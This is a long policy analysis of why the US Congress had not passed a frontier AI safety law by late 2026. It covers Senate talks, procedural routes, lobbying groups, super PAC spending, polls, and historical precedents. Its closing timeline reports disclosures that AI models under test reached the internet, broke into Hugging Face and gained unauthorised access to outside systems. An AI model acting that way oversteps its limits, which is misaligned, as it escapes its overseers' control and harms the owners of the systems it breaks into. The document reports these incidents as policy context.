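The bill that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in 2026 had better prospects than most. Thune was the majority leader and could give it floor time, Cruz chaired the committee that would handle it, and Klobuchar could bring in Democratic votes. On 10 September, they were considering introducing it as early as the following week (Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

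Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations and had made her concerns public the day before. Gold (2026) explains in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the dispute was over how far the bill should go. Cantwell opposed a light-touch approach, and opposed preempting state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

On 15 September Thune said he would see whether the bill "gets any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, didn't expect a vote, citing the short calendar and other priorities. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill two weeks later, and that both Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new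 Congress.

That same day, 29 September, Mark Warner tried to pass the Democrats' AI Safety Board bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate skip committee, debate and cloture and pass a bill at once if nobody objects. Cruz objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he argued that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He argued that any federal standard must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily or behind closed doors.

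Cruz had a point about haste, since Warner's bill did not have a number yet. But Cruz chaired the committee that could have given it a hearing. Warner probably expected the objection, but senators can make a request they know will fail in order to force an opponent to take a public position.

By November, Cruz had turned his attention from the lame-duck session to the next Congress, in which he said he hoped the two parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. He said conversations had begun, but he will have less control over them. Cantwell is the obvious candidate to chair the Commerce Committee under a Democratic majority, so her objections would shape the text from the start. Republicans would then have to decide whether to provide the last four votes.

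Four Republican senators have put their names to binding measures or tried to negotiate one: Thune, Cruz, Hawley, and John Kennedy of Louisiana. Together with 56 Democratic votes, that is just enough for cloture on paper. But the four want different things. Hawley wants mandatory federal testing. Kennedy wants companies, not the government, to control a "kill switch". Cruz wants federal rules to deal with state laws, which might lose the bill some of those Democratic votes.

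The delay was partly deliberate. Many Democrats already preferred in June to wait until after the election, when they might have more say over the final bill, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. They did gain seats, but waiting took at least seven months, during which frontier models continued to change, and Trump can still veto a bill.

### A bill that did pass

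Congress was able to pass a major bill with votes from both parties that autumn, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which speeds up federal permits for energy projects, factories and other construction. The Senate passed it on 19 November by 62 votes to 33. The House passed it on 1 December by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favour and 11 Republicans against (Lott, 2026, *Trump Gets His Permitting Overhaul As 46 Democrats Cross Over*).

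The senior members of both parties on two Senate committees negotiated BAAJA throughout the two-year Congress. They published a compromise on 30 September, revised it during the election recess, and on 9 November won a vote of 73 to 25 to take it up, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). Senators filed more than 170 amendments but could not agree which to vote on, and adopted none. To avoid starting again in the House, the Senate put the text into an unrelated tax bill that the House had already passed. The House then only had to accept the Senate's version. The rule for that vote, which allowed no amendments, passed by 213 to 210.

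Opponents thought this was far too quick. Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026) reports that Our Revolution, a progressive group, complained that BAAJA had skipped the usual Senate hearings and markup. The complaint is fair, but the bill's progress also shows how little the formal steps matter once committee leaders from both parties agree on a text. The AI negotiators never reached such an agreement.

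BAAJA offered something to members who disagreed about energy. It eased rules for oil and gas drilling, also covered renewable and nuclear projects, and limited an administration's power to revoke permits that an earlier one had granted. A frontier AI law has fewer such benefits to offer, because its main benefit is preventing accidents.

The greatest difference was Trump's strong support for BAAJA, which he called perhaps the "Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in decades". Even so, its final votes fell short of the two thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. In the Senate, where 95 members voted, it was two votes short of the 64 needed. In the House, where 425 members voted, it was 35 short of the 284 needed. Some members might have voted differently after a veto, but a frontier AI law that Trump opposed would need a broader coalition than this one.

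### Ways round the usual hurdles

Unanimous consent is the fastest route and the easiest to block. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy planned to use it for his kill-switch bill on 16 September, because he thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably in the lame-duck session too. The bill has not become law. The procedure suits measures that no senator is willing to block openly, and few serious restrictions on wealthy companies are in that position.

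A discharge petition signed by 218 House members can force a House vote on a bill that a committee has held for at least 30 legislative days, but it has no force in the Senate. In November 2025 a petition forced a vote on releasing the government's files on the financier Jeffrey Epstein, a release Trump had opposed. After the petition reached 218 signatures, Trump changed his position, the House passed the bill by 427 to 1, the Senate agreed by unanimous consent, and he signed it. Before the 2026 election Democrats held 214 House seats, so four Republican signatures could have been enough to force a vote on an AI bill. The FRONTIER Act was probably too new to qualify before the House left in September. In 2027 Democratic leaders can schedule the House vote themselves.

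Must-pass bills are a more promising route. The usual one is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy and has passed Congress every year for more than six decades. Members attach other measures to it because opponents, including the president, must then accept them or reject the whole package. Trump vetoed the act in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a legal protection for internet platforms. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term.

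According to Lau and colleagues, members of both parties were trying in November 2026 to add limits on AI chip exports to the next defence act, with support from Johnson and Jeffries. Those limits would restrict Nvidia's sales to China without restricting what American developers can train. But Congress could use the same route to pass incident reporting or mandatory testing in late 2027. The defence act still needs cloture, and its managers try to keep out anything that could stop it from passing, so a short provision with sponsors in both parties would have a much better chance than a 200-page bill.

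Budget reconciliation, a procedure for bills on taxes and spending, limits debate in the Senate, so these bills can't be filibustered and 51 votes are enough to pass them. The Byrd rule keeps most regulation out of reconciliation bills. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other effects. Keeping the provision then takes 60 votes.

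A ban on unreasonably risky releases would almost certainly fail this test, even with a fine attached, because the revenue would be incidental to the ban. A tax on training compute might pass, as might funding for a federal testing laboratory. In 2025 Republicans tried to include a moratorium on state AI laws in a reconciliation bill by tying it to federal broadband money, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

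Democrats could also abolish the filibuster for ordinary bills. A simple majority can do this by setting a new Senate precedent, so they could succeed even if five of their 56 senators voted no. But neither this nor reconciliation would help them much while Trump is president. They would no longer need four Republicans for cloture, although they would still need 11 to override a veto. Without the filibuster, a later Republican majority could also repeal the law more easily.

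### What would Trump sign?

Trump's public statements give the sponsors of strict bills little encouragement. In mid-September he called the warnings about AI a "hoax", wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and claimed the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. When reporters asked on 29 September why the companies should regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." In December AP still described him as bristling at anything that might hinder the industry.

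These remarks are about regulation in general and are not a threat to veto a particular frontier bill. Trump has also asked Congress to pass an AI law he favors. In March the White House published a legislative framework seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace differing state rules. It also called for protecting children, preventing a surge in electricity costs, respecting intellectual property and preventing censorship. In September Trump signed an accord acknowledging that Congress might one day codify the companies' commitments.

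A bill that turned those commitments into duties and preempted state law would therefore have a reasonable chance of his signature. Democrats would be harder to win over, since Cantwell opposes preemption under a weak standard and Trahan has just rewritten her bill to avoid it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats look for ways to align their proposals with the March framework, but told AP it may be hard to do that and still convince constituents that the law addresses their concerns.

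Expectations for 2027 are mixed. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, sees "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that on a panel on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and the privacy advocate Alan Butler did not expect one. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, expected some movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive. On the present numbers, a narrow law that Trump agrees to sign is more likely than a strict one that 11 Republican senators help to pass without him.

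## Who supports binding limits, and who opposes them?

Nearly every organised group in American AI politics, including the White House, now wants some kind of federal law on AI. They want different laws, though, and a sponsor who adds a provision to win over one group often loses the support of another.

| Group | What it mainly wants | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisations | Mandatory audits; for some, a halt to frontier development | With companies and hawks over a halt |
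| Progressives | A pause, a ban on superintelligence, a new department | With hawks over China; with the White House over any mandatory limit |
| Unions | Protection for jobs, bargaining over AI at work | With companies that sell automation |
| Populist conservatives | Federal testing, liability, protection for children | With the White House and technology investors |
| National-security hawks | Government testing, limits on chip exports | With Nvidia; with anyone who wants a pause |
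| Child-safety campaigners | Rules for chatbots that minors use | With the industry over preempting state laws |
| Data-centre campaigners | Local bans, lower electricity bills | With companies and the White House |
| Frontier companies | One national rule, with tests and audits they can meet | With progressives over a pause; with each other over strictness |
| Trade groups and investors | A light national rule that overrides state laws | With states and safety organisations |
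| White House | Voluntary commitments and a "minimally burdensome" standard | With supporters of mandatory testing |

### From audits to a halt

AI safety organisations agree that companies should not be their own judges, but differ on how far a law should go. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants to require audits of every frontier developer. Irreplaceable, a new campaign group, wants to halt all frontier development. AP reported that the group launched a seven-figure campaign in early December, based on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, believes a pause would give a slow Congress enough time to write a good law. But Congress would first have to pass the pause, which would probably be harder than passing an audit rule.

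Progressives in Congress want something close to what Irreplaceable wants. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, has called for a pause and a superintelligence ban on "day 1" of the new Congress. She is an original sponsor of the Sanders and Casar bill, which would pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system. Two Michigan Democrats hold similar views. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, and Representative-elect William Lawrence ran against local data centres and called for a pause on AI development, according to Crowell & Moring.

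Unions and child-safety groups care more about how people use AI than about how companies train it. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, wants workers to be able to bargain over AI at work. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, has campaigned for limits on companion chatbots. Both opposed the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws. A frontier bill could win their support by leaving state AI laws in place, or by including provisions for workers or children, such as the child protection plans in Doug Fiefia's Utah bill.

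Populist conservatives share the progressives' distrust of large technology companies. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, attended the same AI conference as Sanders in September, according to the Los Angeles Times. Josh Hawley has gone further and sponsored bills. He introduced the federal testing bill with Richard Blumenthal and the AI Agent Accountability Act, which addresses liability for hacking, with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. Distrust of the companies gives these conservatives a reason to defy the White House on AI, but few Republican senators have joined Hawley so far.

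National-security hawks want the government to examine dangerous models before anyone else can use them. On 10 November Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate the model, with a possible extension of 30 days, and developers could generally release it only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This comes close to licensing, which Trump expressly declined to authorise in his June order. Gottheimer also argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, so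 he would probably reject a law that relied on private auditors alone.

### Where the demands meet and clash

Incident reporting has perhaps the widest support. It is in Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act and in the policy frameworks of both Maria Cantwell and El-Sayed. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also asked for it, along with liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. Evidently, not all business leaders outside the AI industry oppose regulation. Supporting incident reporting also doesn't commit anyone to further measures, so it can appeal both to hawks who want to learn about cyber capabilities and to progressives who want evidence for stricter rules.

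Many of the same people disagree about a pause. Hawks fear it would let China take the lead, and would rather slow China down by restricting chip exports. Sanders answers that the United States should negotiate with China, as Ronald Reagan did with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev over nuclear weapons. That will not reassure hawks who doubt that China would keep an agreement.

Audits offer more room for a trade. The large developers have already promised the White House that they will hire external auditors, so a legal duty would add little to their costs. In return, much of the industry wants one national rule. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post on 18 November, has asked the industry whether it would rather be regulated by the federal government or by 50 states. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he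 is drafting a testing, auditing and disclosure bill. But he would reject any bill that stopped states from going further, and the industry values that limit on states more than any other part of the bargain.

### How the companies have split

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges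 slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis did not ask for what Irreplaceable proposes. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they are. His proposal supports a law requiring audits with deep access to the company, but gives little support to a ban on training. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the general idea without naming a law that would enforce it.

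The companies may need a law before they can slow down together. The Business Times pointed out that antitrust enforcers might not allow competitors to coordinate their pace. A statute could remove that doubt by setting the pace itself or by exempting safety agreements from antitrust rules.

Commercial pressure works against restraint. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment", according to Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026). Anthropic, whose leader had made the appeal, kept preparing to sell its own shares. Others in the industry were less convinced that companies should slow down at all, and ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described a split over the idea within four days of the essay.

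The companies are also divided internally. OpenAI has called for mandatory testing and supported the Illinois audit law, while its president, Greg Brockman, has been among the largest donors to a political group that wants light regulation. A researcher on OpenAI's safety staff and an engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, endorsed the Sanders and Casar ban. Trade groups sometimes disagree with the largest developers. TechNet opposed the Illinois audit requirement even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, so legislators who hear from a trade group should check with the companies directly.

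### The super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it does not coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light rules and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of that money went to elections.

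NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the totals after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

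Together the networks spent at least $117 million. Stan cites a figure of $79 million from Tech Influence Watch, an independent tracker that counted only House and Senate races. The more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race explains a little of the difference.

Leading the Future's higher success rate is poor evidence of influence, because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. The largest sum spent on such a race was $4.8 million, which two committees linked to Leading the Future spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

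Public First did better with Democrats than with Republicans. The winning candidates it backed include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Several Republicans it backed lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. This is a problem for the group because a strict federal law will almost certainly need Republican votes. A smaller pro-regulation group, Guardrails Alliance, spent over $1 million against two candidates, one from each party, both of whom lost.

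The most expensive contest was a Democratic House primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and he finished second to Micah Lasher. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the group did not gain an ally. Bores's defeat may still have worried other legislators. It also angered OpenAI employees, and Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again.

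Some of the candidates Leading the Future helped don't share its views. Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, endorsed state AI regulation, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, called for "federal guardrails". But the group may not need much loyalty, because blocking a bill takes far fewer votes than passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The group's donors will benefit if lawmakers who feel obliged to listen to it can weaken a bill or delay it for a year.

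### What do the polls measure?

In an AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing "too fast", including about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. These answers are of limited use to someone drafting a bill, because respondents didn't have to weigh any trade-offs and "human control" could mean an audit, an off switch or a complete ban.

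Questions that force a choice are more informative, and more respondents chose safety in all three surveys below. In 2025, Gallup asked about keeping safety rules even if development slowed. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a choice between a careful approach and a rapid one meant to keep ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey that asked about stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

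The costs in these questions were hypothetical, and people may be less willing to accept them once they are real. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) adds to that doubt. It reports a September survey of 2,051 adults by CBS News and YouGov, in which Americans wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it, but most also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. It would be hard to design a policy that satisfied all those wishes, and senators on either side of the argument can cite the findings that support their position.

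The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, offered its respondents more concrete alternatives. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its report, shows that they preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The wording probably widened that margin, because the first option mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons while the second left all responsibility to users. Respondents also preferred standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's, by 66% to 21%, which is a fairer test because both options would restrict companies. That ban, the closest any of these surveys comes to a limit on training, beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, so voters seem willing to accept a ban when the only alternative is to do nothing.

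| Poll | Date and sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September 2026; US adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems? | 66% to 21% |
| Swartz | 3–7 April 2026; 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the lead may go to China? | Majority for stricter rules |
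| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025; 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach, or rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% to 20% |
| Gallup | 2025; US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or go as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% to 9% |

### Does public concern become votes in Congress?

In NBC's exit poll on 3 November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. This is weak evidence of a mandate, because voters rated each issue separately and more of them gave the same weight to other issues. *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (Bolt, 2026) reports that 90% did so for corruption, 89% for the cost of living and 74% for the war with Iran.

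When people have to rank issues, AI falls much further. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC poll in which only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. For *The Receipts* (2026), Xu, Tang and Smedley asked 3,000 midterm voters to choose the five issues that most affected their vote. The six leading issues they list range from the cost of living, at 60%, to immigration, at 30%, and do not include AI. A member of Congress can reasonably conclude that many voters care about AI but few will decide their vote on it.

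The exit poll question also combined AI with data centres, though the two can lead to quite different laws. Voters sided against data centres in at least 39 of 41 local ballot measures. In Texas, Ohio and Georgia, Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won governorships that Republicans had long held, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Reason says voters' main worry about data centres is their effect on electricity prices. A cap on training compute would not reduce an existing data centre's effect on those prices, and a local ban on data centres would not stop a company from training the same model in another state.

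Congress could answer much of this anger without regulating frontier models. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, has a bill to make data centres pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure. A bill like that is easier to explain to voters than an audit of catastrophic risk, and it would let members say they had acted on AI. The AI Policy Institute's survey suggests safeguards might also reduce the opposition. Support for banning a local data centre fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from a centre with no AI-specific rules to one with mandatory safeguards. But those safeguards covered workers and transparency as well as extreme risks, so it isn't clear which of them reduced support for a ban.

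Party loyalty weakens the pressure further. Most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their own area and still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). An exit poll commissioned by the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, as NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports. Yet Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. One explanation, suggested by Reason, is that Republican candidates had turned against data centres too, leaving little contrast between the parties. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI.

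Public opinion seems to have made open opposition to all regulation risky. In a syndicated report republished by NDTV Profit, Alex Jacquez of the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collective said that members will fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending. Neither Donalds nor McAdams adopted the position of the group that had helped them, which fits that view. But a member can satisfy a worried public with a weak AI law almost as easily as with a strong one, because hardly any voters will compare the texts. The organised groups, which will compare them, have more say over the details.

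### The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On 19 November the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the first congressional caucus devoted to AI safety. Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026) lists 26 founding members in addition to the three chairs, 19 Democrats and seven Republicans. These members include sponsors of most of the competing House bills, among them Casar and Ansari, who want a ban, as well as Obernolte and Gottheimer.

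A caucus is an informal group that cannot amend a bill or bring it to the floor. This one plans to brief members quickly after serious AI incidents, draft proposals and endorse existing bipartisan bills. It could be most useful to members outside the committees that handle AI, who otherwise have little chance to influence a bill before they vote on it.

The caucus's membership is so broad that it will be hard for the group to support anything very strict. Whitesides says the choice between doing nothing and banning AI is a false one, and the founders refer to "targeted guardrails" in their statement. The FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and Gottheimer's testing bill all have sponsors from both parties, and the caucus would be more likely to endorse them than Casar's ban.

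Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls the number of Republicans in the caucus notable, given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Three of the seven founding Republicans represent Utah, where the White House had helped kill Fiefia's bill nine months earlier. With Moran, the caucus has eight Republicans, about a quarter of the number House Democrats would need to override a veto. Joining a caucus is also a much smaller step than voting against the president.

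## Do accidents and warnings lead to laws?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all passed laws binding frontier AI developers without a disaster, so legislatures don't always need one to act. Still, people who follow AI policy often predict that Congress will bind developers only after a disaster. Shocks have revived stalled federal proposals before, and 2026 brought both accidents and warnings.

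### Policy windows and focusing events

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how issues reach lawmakers. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises it as three "streams" that run through politics largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a situation as something government should fix. In the policy stream, experts and staff work out proposals, sometimes years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and shifts in public mood. A new policy has a chance when all three come together during a brief "policy window", often because someone with a proposal was waiting for the moment.

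A disaster mainly affects the problem stream. Kingdon called such a shock a focusing event, and Thomas Birkland later defined the term more strictly. Under his definition, the event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must do harm or reveal possible harm concentrated on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at almost the same time. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) apply this definition to the COVID-19 pandemic in *During Disaster*. Birkland called these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand whether one will have much effect. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he found that organised groups often fight afterward to expand the issue or contain it.

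Later scholars divided Kingdon's policy window into an "agenda window", when a problem gets attention and somebody produces a proposal, and a "decision window", when the proposal has to survive party bargaining and vetoes. An accident can open the agenda window without opening the decision window.

### Three shocks that led to action

| Shock | First reports | Already waiting | Outcome | Time taken |
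|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide deaths | 11 October 1937 | A drug bill dating from 1933 | Signed 25 June 1938 | 8½ months |
| Thalidomide birth defects | 20 November 1961 | Senator Kefauver's drug bill | Signed 10 October 1962 | Nearly 11 months |
| Cuban missile crisis | October 1962 | Test ban proposals dating from 1955 | Senate approval 24 September 1963 | 11 months |

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for infections, dissolved in a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company had tested the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the law didn't require it to test for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied it contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would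 have had no power to recover it, according to Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*.

According to the FDA, a bill to replace the weak 1906 drug law had been stalled in Congress for five years when it passed. Ballentine writes that legislators had settled most of their arguments by 1937. The deaths therefore sped up a bill that was nearly ready, and Congress added a section on new drugs to prevent a similar disaster.

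Thalidomide, a sedative, caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. Few were in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had delayed the drug's approval by asking for more safety data. In July 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide's effects to revive his drug bill, which he later said had been losing momentum. Americans then learned that the manufacturer had already distributed over 2.5 million tablets to doctors for loosely supervised trials, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. President Kennedy signed the bill about three months later.

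That case should encourage anyone who hopes to pass laws before a catastrophe at home, since most of the harm happened abroad. But the law didn't fit the accident very well. Its best-known requirement was that companies prove a new drug works, and thalidomide did work as a sedative. The new controls on clinical trials addressed the problem more directly.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty came after a near miss, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Soviet Union first proposed a ban on nuclear tests in 1955, and talks repeatedly stalled over inspections. In September 1961 the United States and Britain suggested a ban on atmospheric tests alone, which would need no inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. After the missile crisis both superpowers wanted to ease tensions. In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space,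 and negotiators finished the text in ten days. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty did not restrict missiles in Cuba or anywhere else. Kimball and Boese note in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that public anger about radioactive fallout also helped to produce it, so the Cuban missile crisis was not the only cause. Kennedy won over the military by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests. Once the visible explosions stopped, pressure for a complete ban faded, and governments did not finish negotiating one until 1996. A modest AI law passed after a scare could likewise reduce public pressure for stronger rules.

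### The recombinant DNA bills

Recombinant DNA techniques let biologists combine genetic material from different organisms. In 1973 some scientists using them warned that an altered bacterium might cause disease. Researchers postponed certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned the precautions into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH money, though other federal agencies soon adopted them.

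The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that Congress would legislate on recombinant DNA in some form. Members introduced 12 bills during the 1977–78 Congress, proposing measures from laboratory licensing to a complete moratorium. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that two major bills got through committee but neither reached the floor.

Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* describes how scientists lobbied intensively against the recombinant DNA bills and legislators gradually lost interest. Fredrickson ran the NIH at the time and was glad to see the bills fail. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo for a House subcommittee, reports that nobody in Congress disputed that the NIH guidelines should be the safety standard. However, the bills contained so much administrative detail that members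 loaded them with procedural amendments.

Supporters also disagreed about preemption. Universities wanted federal rules to override local ones, but environmental groups did not. In June 1978 the House bill had a strong override clause and the Senate bill had none, according to The Harvard Crimson.

Meanwhile, the problem came to seem less serious. Experts on infection thought the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to cause an epidemic, most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and no accident had occurred. Congress had a workable solution but less and less reason to hurry.

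The resemblance to AI in 2026 is fairly close, since in both cases insiders gave the warning, companies accepted voluntary rules, and legislators quarrelled over preemption. But the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing grants, while the White House accord has no comparable penalty. The biologists also grew less worried as they learned more, which has not happened at the AI companies. The precedent suggests that voluntary compliance can reduce the pressure on Congress to legislate, but it gives little assurance that AI would turn out as well without a law.

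### The disasters that changed nothing

The three successes above are a biased sample, since each is listed only because a law or treaty followed. Suppose Congress legislated after five of 20 disasters. Someone who started with those five laws and looked for their causes would find a disaster behind each one, even though only 25% of the disasters led to a law.

School shootings attract enormous attention, but DeLeo and colleagues observe that they do not often change policy, partly because opposing sides fill the debate with competing explanations. They also cite research finding that single events tend not to create opportunities for policy change, and that experience accumulated over several events is more likely to do so. One clear exception is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

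A disaster is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for passing a law. It seems to help most when a bill is ready and its opponents have few objections left.

Waiting for an accident before passing laws is a worse strategy for AI than it was for medicines. In 1937 inspectors recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons of Elixir Sulfanilamide produced. Nobody can recover a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, and the harms that frontier AI laws address could be far greater than the deaths the elixir caused.

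### 2026 as a test

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that models under test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| By 3 September | Anthropic discloses three cases, and Meta one, in which models gained unauthorised access to outside systems |
| 3 September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announce their superintelligence ban |
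| 12 September | Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower development, and leaders of three rival laboratories endorse the idea |
| 29 September | AI companies sign the voluntary White House accord |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of the next Congress |
| 4 December | Congress has still passed no frontier statute |

The disclosures did affect the agenda. Sanders's office cited the incidents at all three companies as the reason for his bill, according to MeriTalk (2026). Lieu and Moran filed theirs two days after OpenAI's announcement, though they may have started drafting it earlier. The FRONTIER Act developed from a draft published in June, so the incidents cannot have inspired its main ideas.

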